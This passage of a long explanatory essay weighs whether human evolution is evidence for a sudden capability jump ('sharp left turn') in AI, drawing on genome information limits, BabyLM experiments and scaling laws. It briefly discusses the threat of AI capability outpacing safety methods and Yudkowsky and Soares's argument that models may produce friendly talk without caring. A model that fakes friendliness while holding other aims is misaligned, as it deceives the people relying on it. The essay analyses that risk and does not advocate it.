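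Pope gives another explanation for the human jump. In most species, nearly all of what a generation learns dies with it. Selection makes only one small adjustment to the genome per generation, while each individual brain makes about a billion updates. Any species that kept even a little of that learning would therefore progress much faster.

Humans found one in culture. Pope supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in what it teaches its children:

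1.2 billion updates ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

On this estimate, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than the genome does. This treats one brain update as worth as much as one generation of selection, although Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more. Individual brains could have improved quite smoothly all along, and the jump came when people began passing on what they had learned instead of it being lost when they died.

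According to Pope, AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result, rather than training millions of small models, deleting them all and keeping only a slightly better recipe. Pope doubted that all the tuning OpenAI did for GPT-4 used as much computation as the final run. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

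Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop, and later work removed nearly all of that loop and got about the same performance.

New models usually start from random parameters, so some work is lost between one model and the next, but there is much less of it to recover. If each model uses ten times as much computation as the one before, all of its predecessors together used about a ninth as much as it does. Reusing all of that computation would add about 11 percent, compared with Pope's factor of 100,000 for culture.

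Pope argues that to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer loop, and let it run without supervision. Pope considers this a terrible way to build AI even for someone who cares only about capability, and concludes that human evolution provides no evidence for a sudden jump in AI. Pope thinks rapid progress could still come by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research or collecting their own training data, but expects the change to be less abrupt.

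The weakness of the brain count does little to weaken Pope's argument, which depends only on the speed of culture. History is much better evidence for that speed than any count of brain updates. If the brain made one update per night, the same arithmetic would give 7,300 ÷ 10,000, or less than one, which would make culture slower than evolution. The 480 generations since the first farms show that this is false.

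Whether AI training lacks the imbalance depends partly on what counts as the inner loop. If it is in-context learning, one lifetime is one stretch of text. Kimi K2 processed 4,096 tokens at a time for most of its pretraining, and the largest K2-Horizon model handled about 500,000 at a time in its last stages. Even if every token counts as an inner step, a lifetime of 500,000 steps is more than 2,000 times shorter than one with Pope's 1.2 billion updates. Reasoning models that work on a problem for a long time before the answer is scored are somewhat closer to evolution in this respect. But their training adjusts the model using the text of each attempt, and natural selection doesn't use an animal's thoughts this way.

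### Animals that already taught their young

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that many animals do pass on what they have learned. Young animals copy their parents, and beavers inherit dams. Kulveit also pointed to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. They make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey's cortex, which suggests that monkeys had already evolved substantial brain machinery for learning by imitation. If keeping what brains learn was worth a factor of 100,000, and monkeys had the neurons to do it, why did none of them build a civilisation?

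Pope replied that animals already passed on as much knowledge to their young as their means of transmission allowed. A young chimpanzee learns roughly what its mother learned at the same age, so each generation gets the same fixed advantage beyond what its genes provide and adds nothing to it. Human culture could keep growing because children learned what their parents knew plus whatever the parents had discovered.

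This explains why chimpanzees stayed where they were, but not what removed the limit for humans. Kulveit thinks nobody knows. One possibility is that ideas began to spread like an infection. An outbreak dies out if each sick person infects 0.9 others on average, but becomes an epidemic if each infects 1.1. In the same way, a very small change in the brain or in language could have had enormous effects. Pope's essay was meant to show that such a sudden jump is less likely.

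Kulveit also doubted that AI development wastes so little. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4 and then opened a new chat, the model would have retained nothing. That resembles the loss when an animal dies, although what a model picks up in one conversation is tiny compared with its training. Some of what models produce does reach their successors. For example, the pretraining text for *K2-Horizon* included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. This fits Pope's view that AI already has something like culture, and so already has a way to pass on what it learns. But it also means that models could pass on more than they do now.

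### How much evidence one jump provides

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) disputed the conditions themselves, asking "Why billions?" He argued that an inner learner only has to be better than the outer loop at whatever matters, and that it makes no difference whether anyone created it deliberately. Pope answered that the list covers only jumps that happen for the same reason as the human one and was never meant to include all the ways AI could go wrong.

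Mowshowitz also thought that Pope's two remaining routes to rapid progress looked a lot like culture. AI that improves AI training resembles people working out how to teach others, and AI that gathers training data resembles people writing textbooks for their children. If many copies of a system could do the work of human researchers at computer speed, development might accelerate by orders of magnitude without any billion-to-one imbalance. Pope accepted a moderate similarity for gathering data and a low one for research, since humans have never been able to redesign their own brains. Pope added that a sharp left turn requires safety methods to fail as well as rapid progress.

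I think the crux is an argument about probability, and Bayes' rule makes it easier to see. Suppose there may be some general cause that makes learning systems jump, in AI as well as in evolution. After seeing the human jump, the odds that this cause exists are

new odds = old odds × P(jump if the cause exists) ÷ P(jump if it doesn't)

On Pope's reading, Soares puts the first probability near 1 and the second near 0, so the human jump is very strong evidence. Pope puts both near 1, because the wasted learning made a jump almost certain anyway. The ratio is then 1 and the odds don't change.

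Mowshowitz argues that people would surely have felt reassured about AI if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress, with humans consciously pursuing their genetic fitness. Mowshowitz concludes that if such a gradual history would have lowered the odds of a jump in AI, the actual history must raise them. Pope replied that such a world is close to impossible, and that observing it would have overturned nearly everything Pope believes about how learning processes gain abilities.

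That reply is consistent, but it requires the second probability to be very close to 1. Kulveit's monkeys are a reason to doubt that it is so high. They could imitate, and they too lost most of what they learned, but no jump followed. If wasted learning had only an even chance of leading to a jump without any general cause, the human case would double the odds that the cause exists, raising a prior probability of 20 percent to 33 percent.

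## How much information evolution could pass on

Hardly any of what an animal learns reaches its offspring's genes, so what a newborn's brain inherits from evolution comes almost entirely through DNA. The inheritance is therefore roughly capped by how much information the genome can hold, a limit neuroscientists call the genomic bottleneck. If the genome has room for something like a trained model's parameters, evolution could have done for the child what pretraining does for the model, but if it has much less room, evolution must have supplied something more compact.

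### The size of the genome

The human genome is about 3 billion base pairs long. Each base pair is one of four possible letters, which takes 2 bits to specify:

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes

Patel, like many people, puts the genome at 3 gigabytes. That is its size as a text file, which uses a whole byte for each letter when two bits are enough, so the figure is four times too high. Correcting it strengthens Patel's argument, which depends on the genome being small.

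Most of those 750 megabytes do little. Patel notes that 1 to 2 percent of the genome, or 7.5 to 15 megabytes, codes for proteins. But other stretches of DNA control when and where cells use their genes, which also matters for building a brain. A broader measure counts all the DNA where small changes usually leave an animal with fewer offspring. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) say that this includes at least 7 percent of the human sequence. They take the whole genome to be 700 megabytes, so 7 percent is 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 average-length English books. The part that concerns the brain is smaller, but hard to separate because many genes that help build the brain also help build other organs.

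Peck and Waxman call the 49 megabytes a naive estimate, because a letter can matter without selection having chosen it. In their model, every letter affects how all the others work. A population with 5 million letters per genome goes through only about 17 beneficial mutations before it gets stuck because any single change would be harmful. Counting the letters that selection then protects would give 10 million bits, but nearly all of those letters are random ones the population started with.

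The count can also be too low. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) points out that selection may favour a DNA letter too weakly for anyone to detect. If thousands of such letters influence the same trait, they can together hold a lot of information. So 50 megabytes is only a convenient round figure, though the total cannot exceed 750 megabytes.

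### What a model and a brain can store

Engineers usually store a parameter in one or two bytes, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1.6 to 3.2 terabytes. But much of that space may hold nothing useful.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models can store by training them on random data, which has no patterns to learn and so can be predicted only by memorising it. As they added more data, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used made-up facts instead and found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but using 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results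 into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

DeepSeek's model could hold 400 to 720 gigabytes at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many. DeepSeek's model also divides its parameters among experts, but that may not matter much, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much as models of the same total size with 32 experts.

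The number of bits stored per synapse in the brain is a guess. At 1 to 4 bits each, 10^14 synapses would store 12.5 to 50 terabytes. That covers only the strengths of the connections. Recording which of 100 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take another log2(10^11) ≈ 37 bits per synapse, which adds about 460 terabytes.

| Store | Size | Multiple of the whole genome |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the genome under selection (at least 7 percent) | About 50 megabytes | 0.07 |
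| Whole human genome | 750 megabytes | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter | 400 to 720 gigabytes | 530 to 960 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a file | 1.6 to 3.2 terabytes | 2,100 to 4,300 |
| Strengths of 10^14 synapses, at 1 to 4 bits each | 12.5 to 50 terabytes | 17,000 to 67,000 |
| List of where 10^14 synapses lead | 460 terabytes | 610,000 |

Even a small language model can store more information than the genome. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, more than twice the genome's 6 billion. They estimate that this capacity exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks.

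A trained model has a bottleneck too, but a much wider one. If a token carries about 4 bits of information, DeepSeek's corpus holds 1.3 × 10^14 bits, and the model has room for at most 4 or 5 percent of them. It can't memorise everything, so it has to find patterns. Morris and colleagues found that as they enlarged the training data, models memorised until they reached capacity, then memorised less and began to generalise.

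### How fast selection can add information

The genome's size limits how much information it can hold at one time. A separate question is how quickly selection can put information there.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information by how unlikely a genome would be to arise by chance. If a fraction *p* of the population carries a variant and selection spreads it to everyone, the gain is

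log2(1/p) bits

A variant that starts in 1 of 1,024 individuals therefore adds 10 bits by the time everyone has it. While it spreads, individuals without it leave fewer offspring. Kimura expressed this loss of fitness as a load, L, and showed that information accumulates in proportion to it. With Kimura's estimate of 0.199 for the load:

L ÷ ln 2 = 0.199 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 0.29 bits per generation

Kimura estimated that this would have added about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when many of the main animal groups appeared.

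Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit from a 1995 paper. If each couple has N offspring and two of them survive to breed, the long-term gain is at most about

log2(N/2) bits per generation

That is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. Worden counts only information that shows up in an animal's body or behaviour. For example, a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown. All traits share the total, which leaves less than 1 bit per generation for the brain.

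The physicist David MacKay got a much higher number in 1999 by taking sex into account. MacKay's model genome has G letters, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. In a population of random genomes, that number varies by around √G between individuals. If the less fit half dies before breeding, the average rises by an amount of the same order. Without sex, offspring are near-copies of one parent, so the variation soon runs out and the population gains at most about 1 bit per generation. With sex, offspring get new mixtures of their parents' letters, which restores the variation and lets the population gain about √G bits again in the next generation. For a genome of 10^8 bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

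Worden considers this absurd and gives the example of a fish that evolves a detector for electric fields. Suppose the detector takes 40 bits to specify and raises the fish's fitness by 20 percent. If it evolves in ten stages, it needs at least 1,300 generations, a rate of at most about 0.03 bits per generation. At MacKay's rate, it could appear in one generation. But the example follows a single trait, and sex helps in MacKay's model because thousands of changes can spread at the same time.

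Worden also objects that fitness is more like a product than a sum. An eye or a chain of chemical reactions works only if all its parts do, just as a product is zero if any factor is zero. This objection is good for parts that are useless without each other, but weaker for traits such as height, which thousands of genetic differences each affect slightly.

### A more general limit

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that covers both cases. They compare what a population is likely to become under selection with what it would become by chance alone. If ψ is the probability of an outcome with selection and φ its probability without, the information is the sum over all outcomes of

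ψ × log2(ψ ÷ φ)

When selection fixes *n* letters exactly and leaves the rest to chance, this comes to 2*n* bits, as one would expect. The information can grow in one generation by at most

k × N × C

N is now the size of the population, and k is 2 if selection affects the choice of both parents and 1 if there is only one parent. C measures how much fitness varies. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, C is 1 bit.

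The factor N makes this limit far higher than the earlier ones, but populations get close to it only when selection is weak. Strong selection can gain as little as 1 bit per unit of C, because much of its effect is to speed up the spread of variants that would have spread anyway. Weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit by slightly changing the odds for many letters whose fate would otherwise depend on chance. Hledík and colleagues say that Kimura and Worden got much lower limits because they left chance out of their calculations.

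Information also has to survive new mutations. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 letters each, where every good letter raised fitness by 1 percent. Selection maintained 88 bits in total, or less than a tenth of a bit per letter. This required fitness variation of only about 0.001 bits per generation. The simulation multiplied the letters' effects on fitness, so Worden's objection to adding them does not by itself restore the lower limit.

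Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, which used the example of sixteen offspring and 3 bits, had a similar problem. Yudkowsky later added a note that a simple simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match the essay's result. In another programmer's version, selection could maintain enough information that the entire human genome might be meaningful.

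### Totals for the human line

At 1 bit per generation, the roughly 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees give

240,000 × 1 bit = 240,000 bits = 30 kilobytes

This is about the size of a 5,000-word text file, and it has to cover every change that selection made to the body as well as the brain.

Hledík and colleagues give a more generous example. With an effective population of 10,000, two selected parents and a C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation:

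240,000 × 600 bits = 1.44 × 10^8 bits = 18 megabytes

They think evolution probably did not gain information this fast for long. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. MacKay's rate could not have lasted either, because at 10,000 bits per generation, a genome of 10^8 bits would be full after 10,000 generations.

Even the upper end of the range from 30 kilobytes to 18 megabytes is only 2 to 5 percent of what a language model with 3 billion parameters could store, at 1 to 2 bits per parameter.

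Evolution had more time over the whole history of animals. Worden counts about 100 million generations in the past 500 million years and supposes, for illustration, that the brain gained a tenth of a bit in each. That makes 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, which Worden treats as an approximate upper limit on the design of any animal brain. But the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago. If our ancestors since then reproduced every 12 days on average, as a small worm does, there were 18 billion generations. At 1 bit each, they could have supplied 2.25 gigabytes, three times what the genome can hold, so the size of the genome would be the tighter limit.

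Worden concludes that humans share about 99 percent of their brain design with other primates, and that human brains grew mostly by adding more of the same circuits. The brain's rapid growth took about 2 million years. At 25 years per generation, that is 80,000 generations, which could pass on 10 kilobytes at 1 bit per generation. Worden gives 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. Worden's conclusion is about the amount of new design, but a small change in design can have large effects. A few DNA letters that prolong the growth of the cortex could add billions of neurons.

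### One gradient step

A gradient step can add far more information than a generation of selection. If DeepSeek's training filled the model to 3.6 bits per parameter in 350,000 steps, the average gain was

5.8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 350,000 ≈ 16 million bits per step

That is about 27,000 times the generous figure of 600 bits per generation, and 16 million times the figure of 1 bit. The real average is probably lower, because the run took more than 350,000 steps and may not have used the model's full capacity to store information.

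The difference arises because each gradient gives a direction for every parameter, while selection depends only on the number of surviving offspring, which reflects all of an animal's genes at once. Yudkowsky and Soares stress this contrast in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They estimate that selection gains a handful of bits per generation, close to Worden's limit but far below what Hledík and colleagues allow. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion holds with either figure.

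They also concede that selection may sometimes find more fundamental improvements than gradient descent does. Gradient descent adjusts numbers within a fixed network design, while selection can act on different ways of building the whole organism.

### What the bottleneck rules out

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador popularized the genomic bottleneck in a 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning*. Patel argues from this limit that evolution cannot have been the brain's pretraining, because the genome is too small to store the resulting parameters. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and loss functions, which define the errors that learning reduces, and that experience then did the equivalent of training the parameters. Adam Marblestone, a guest on Patel's podcast, thinks the loss functions matter more than the hyperparameters.

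Yudkowsky and Soares use the bottleneck to explain why people care about honesty and friendship. Looking honest and friendly helped our ancestors survive, but a few genes could not encode a complete guide to when lying is safe. It was simpler for evolution to produce people who really cared. A model can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can learn to produce friendly talk without caring. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent also favors simple solutions to some degree, but they don't measure how much. Their argument is a reason to doubt that models will acquire human motives by the same route, but a model's capacity alone isn't enough to predict which motives it will acquire.

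Patel is right about how little the genome can store. Even if every letter of it described the brain, it could hold less than 0.2 percent of what DeepSeek's model can store. But evolution's contribution could still have been large, because a short description can determine a great many connections. For example, a network layer that links each of a million pixels to each of a million units has 10^12 separate parameters. If each unit is instead linked only to a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and all units share the same parameters, the layer has only nine. An engineer can write that rule in one line of code, and networks built this way learn to recognise images from far fewer examples than fully connected ones.

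Genes use similar shortcuts. In fruit flies, a limited set of proteins that switch genes on and off guides much of the brain's wiring, which varies little between flies. Unlike Patel, Zador therefore concluded from the bottleneck that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains, and that the genome encodes this structure as compact rules.

A result from the mathematics of prediction helps explain how both can be partly right. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, which considers every possible program for predicting its data and gives shorter programs more weight. If a K-bit program predicts the data well, starting without it adds at most about K bits to the ideal learner's total error. For a program the size of the whole genome, that limit is 6 billion bits, or about 0.0002 bits per token over DeepSeek's 33 trillion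 tokens. An ideal learner with that much text would therefore predict almost as well, on average, without the genome as with it.

Real learners can't try every program, so a good starting design can save them an enormous amount of searching, and with it a lot of data. So although the genome's size limits how much information evolution supplied, it is a poor guide to how much less text a child needs because of that information.

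### Experiments with compact priors

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compressed the parameters of trained networks into a small artificial "genome" and used it to build new networks. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, say that this kind of inheritance speeds up learning, but that it passes learned parameters from one generation to the next, which biological evolution hardly ever does. The 2024 experiment supports the idea that a small genome can carry useful abilities, but it doesn't show that selection could find such a genome.

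Midler and Vazquez evolved networks without letting them pass on what they learned. In each generation, their program briefly trained a population of networks and selected those that performed best afterwards. The selected networks' offspring inherited the parameters from before training, with random noise added. Selection therefore favoured networks that learned well, regardless of how they performed before training.

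One task was to match living things with their attributes, such as a canary with the ability to fly. After 4,000 generations, the networks still performed poorly without further training, but they needed 148 passes through the data to master the task, compared with 1,597 for a network with no evolutionary history. With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes each, evolution used some 40 million passes to save about 1,450.

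eLife published the work as a preprint with reviews, and its editors called the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that alternated between a little training and a little noise, to see how much selection contributed. The same reviewer noted that evolution prepares animals for many tasks, while these networks evolved on the one task they later learned. The other reviewer considered the method a rediscovery of earlier work. A more basic problem for the bottleneck question is that the inherited "genome" was as large as the network itself, because it contained every parameter.

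A third experiment used a short program to generate training data. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on about 160 million tokens that contained no language. The tokens recorded patterns on a grid in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so to predict the rest of a sequence, the model had to work out the rule from the earlier part.

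When the model then trained on ordinary text, it reached the same performance 1.3 to 1.6 times faster than a model that started from random parameters. Its final perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, was 4 to 6 percent lower. Training first on the grids helped more than training first on the same amount of real text. It also sped up learning on mathematics and computer code, again by up to 1.6 times.

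The compact part here is the program that makes the grids, since this first stage doesn't reduce the number of parameters in the model. A genome could similarly specify a process that trains the brain before it experiences the outside world. Something like this happens before birth, when waves of spontaneous activity in the retina help wire the visual system.

Both measured speed-ups are far smaller than the difference in language exposure. Lee and colleagues cut a model's later training by at most about a third, and Midler and Vazquez made learning about eleven times faster on a toy task. DeepSeek's model trained on about 250,000 times as many words as a child hears.

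## Why models need more text than children: experiments and scaling laws

The gap in text between models and children measures what children inherit from evolution only if nothing else explains the gap. Network size might explain it. If a network the size of a brain could learn English from 100 million words with today's training methods, then current models need trillions of tokens because they are small, not because they lack what children inherit. The gap could also arise because the speech children hear is better teaching material than the web.

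If children need less text because the brain has a better learning rule, evolution presumably found that rule. But even a very short rule could save an enormous amount of text, so the number of tokens saved would be a poor measure of how much information evolution supplied.

### Training models on 100 million words

The most direct way to study the gap is to train a model on no more language than a child gets and see what it fails to learn. Entrants in the BabyLM competition do this every year. The main track allows 100 million words of text, and a smaller track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. More than half of the original corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, and the rest included children's books and Wikipedia.

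The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, includes questions such as whether one sentence follows from another.

Warstadt and colleagues compared the 2023 entries with two models that had far more text.

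| Model | Training text | Grammar (BLiMP) | Understanding (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | About 30 billion words | 87% | 79% |
| ELC-BERT, the winner | 100 million words | 85% | 78% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 74% |
| Best standard network | 100 million words | 75% | 70% |
| Best standard network | 10 million words | 63% | 62% |

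ELC-BERT scored slightly higher than Llama 2 on grammar after training on about 1/15,000 as much text. The best entry on BLiMP scored only about three points below people. The GLUE comparison is rougher, because the small models received extra training on each task while Llama 2 was only given examples in its input.

ELC-BERT made up for the missing text by going through its 100 million words more than 450 times, so it processed some 45 billion words in total. In the smaller track, it made more than 2,000 passes. Its design probably mattered too, since it combined several recent improvements to the transformer, the standard type of network for language models. Together, the design and the extra passes let ELC-BERT do better with 10 million words than the standard network did with 100 million.

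The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports that it came within 2.5 points of human performance on BLiMP. But on a test of basic world knowledge, in which models had to tell plausible situations from implausible ones, the best entry scored only 58.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The organisers of the third round limited entrants to about ten passes over the text (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). They retrained GPT-BERT under this limit as a baseline, and none of the new entries in the 100-million-word track beat it. The best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. In the 2026 round, the best English BLiMP score by early May was 80.75 percent, from an entry in the 100-million-word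 track, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The 2023 winner scored 85 percent, but it made more than 450 passes over the text, and the 2026 rules allow only ten.

These results suggest that grammar accounts for little of the gap. A model can learn most of what BLiMP tests from as many words as a child hears, if it is trained on them enough times. World knowledge is different. A 13-year-old who has heard 100 million words knows which everyday situations are plausible, but much of that knowledge came from seeing and doing things, which these models cannot do.

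The small models also lack most of the ability to learn from examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing them that way but found that the ability did not develop reliably with so little text. They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that the circuits behind it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Ten passes over 100 million words come to about 1.3 billion tokens.

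Some researchers doubt that the grammar scores mean as much as they seem to. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object to treating ten passes over a corpus as equivalent to a childhood, since an infant hears each sentence only once. They add that the organisers do not justify their appeal to replayed memories. The choice of test is also open to question, because people can judge a sentence by itself, while the model only has to choose between two. The probability a model assigns to a sentence also depends heavily on the sentence's meaning, so the test may partly measure something other than grammar.

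BabyLM's grammar scores are still good evidence that models can learn basic English syntax without trillions of words, but weaker evidence that they learn it the way children do.

### Whether children hear better text

Parents speak to small children in short sentences about things in front of them, and children hear simple speech before they read complicated prose. If this makes language easier to learn, models might need so much text because most of it is badly chosen or badly ordered.

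In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design with 124 million parameters, on five corpora of about 29 million words each. One was CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. The others were film and television subtitles, Wikipedia, the BabyLM mixture, and artificial conversations written by GPT-4. They scored each model's grammar with Zorro, a test like BLiMP but with simpler vocabulary.

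| Training text | Grammar (Zorro) | Agreement with people on word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Speech with children (CHILDES) | 78.3% | 0.24 |
| Artificial conversations | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 |

Real speech with children was no better than an encyclopedia for learning grammar, and it was the worst of the five datasets for learning which words have similar meanings. In a separate experiment, the order of the conversations hardly mattered. The model scored 75.6 percent when trained on speech to younger children first, 77.6 percent with the ages reversed, and 76.9 percent with the conversations shuffled. Feng and colleagues concluded that children probably have a much more efficient learning algorithm, rather than better data.

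Many BabyLM entrants have looked for an order of training text that helps models learn. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams trained on easier text first, judging difficulty by sentence length, rare words or grammatical complexity, and most found no consistent benefit. The winning GPT-BERT entry moved away from childlike input. Two thirds of its text came from educational web pages and from Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks and stories. According to Bazin and colleagues, only about 10 percent was speech to children.

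CHILDES combines recordings from many unrelated studies, so it doesn't show what one child's language is like. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used recordings from cameras that children aged 6 to 36 months wore at home. They transcribed the speech from 20 English-speaking families and trained a separate model on each family's transcripts. The largest set of transcripts had about 725,000 tokens, and the average had 142,000. All 20 together had 2.8 million, which a child hears in about half a year at the Denver rate.

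Models trained on a single family's transcripts averaged 55 percent on Zorro, and the model for the largest family scored 58. Training on all 20 families together raised the score to 67. Mixing families didn't help by itself, since a model trained on a sample from all 20, equal in size to the largest family's transcripts, scored 57. World knowledge stayed at 50 percent, the level of guessing, however much of this data the model had.

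Some families' speech produced better models than its quantity alone would predict. The helpful features included varied language and the way parents and children interacted, and developmental psychologists consider broadly the same features good for children. Words that were easier for the models to predict also tended to be the ones children learned earlier. The quality of speech therefore probably matters, but Feng and colleagues found nothing in it that would let these networks learn like children.

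Transcripts leave out what the child was looking at when someone spoke. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to associate words with the scenes in which people said them, using 61 hours of video from one child's head camera and the transcribed speech. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's recordings, the network chose the right picture 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by guessing. That is impressive for a network trained on about 1 percent of the child's waking hours, but the test covered only 22 categories, and a two-year-old can often say hundreds of words.

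In the 2024 BabyLM round, none of the entries that combined text with images beat the organisers' baselines. The 2025 round also let a small model write something and learn from a larger model's response, a little like a child talking to a parent. The best entry of this kind scored 54.4 on the language tasks, well below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT achieved by training on text. These early attempts show that adding images or interaction to an ordinary language model does not automatically make it efficient, but they don't rule out that watching and talking help children a great deal.

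### Children get faster at learning words

A child may hear the word "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later may repeat the name of an unfamiliar animal the day after a trip to the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this change in 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Their parents, who spoke English, Norwegian or Japanese, repeatedly marked on a checklist which words their child could say.

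Frank assumed that each word has a difficulty and that each child's ability grows with age. In the model, for a given child and word,

odds that the child says the word ∝ age^κ

where κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If children hear speech at a steady rate and always learn the same amount from each word, κ is 1, and the odds double when age doubles. The actual estimates were between 10.6 and 13.3. With κ at 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A word with odds of 1 to 1,000 at 12 months therefore has odds of about 1.5 to 1 at 24 months, a probability of 60 percent.

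Frank then trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech with children, close to what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ was around 1. Repeated passes over the same text could have hidden an acceleration, so Frank also trained separate models on samples ranging from half a million to 24 million words. These showed no acceleration either. Each tenfold increase in text removes about the same fraction of a language model's remaining avoidable error, while children learn more and more from what they hear.

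Frank suggests two kinds of cause. As the brain matures, children's memory improves and they recognise words faster, so they can take in more of each sentence. Children also learn how to learn. A child who knows the other words in a sentence and can guess what the speaker means has a much better chance of working out the new one.

The size of κ is only a rough guide, because parents reported words that children said, and saying a word also requires control of the mouth and tongue, which a language model doesn't need. The evidence also comes from fitting curves rather than from experiments on children. Still, better pronunciation alone seems unlikely to explain so steep a rise. Models may also speed up once they have enough text, because in-context learning lets them learn new words quickly. If so, the question is why children reach that stage with far less language.

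### How much text a larger network would save

Models may need more text than children because they are smaller than the brain. Larger language models learn more from each token, and the brain has far more connections than any published model has parameters. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with roughly 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model, a 20-fold difference. If one synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, making models larger may be enough to close the gap.

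In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula known by the name of their final model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every word. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited text. The researchers fitted the constants to their results and got α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

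Because the formula adds the two penalties, a larger network can remove only its own. To find out how much text that saves, start with a model that is compute-optimal, meaning that its developer has divided a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens in the best way. Computation is proportional to N × D, so making the network 1 percent larger means using about 1 percent less text. At the best division, such a small trade doesn't change the loss, which requires

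α × (A/N^α) = β × (B/D^β)

The size penalty is therefore β/α, or 0.82, times the data penalty. If the data penalty is 1, the two together are 1.82. An infinitely large network has no size penalty, so its developer could cut the text until the data penalty alone reached 1.82 and still get the same loss. Cutting the text by a factor k multiplies the data penalty by k^β, which gives

k = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

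The answer doesn't depend on E, A or B, so it is the same for compute-optimal models of any size. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found problems in the original fit and estimated α at about 0.35 and β at about 0.37. With those values, an infinitely large network needs about one-seventh as much text as a compute-optimal one. This is the basis for Patel's statement that even infinite parameters would reduce the text needed by only a factor of about 10.

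Most of that saving comes early.

| Increase in parameters | Text saved, 2022 constants | Text saved, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 20 times (Patel's estimate for the brain) | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
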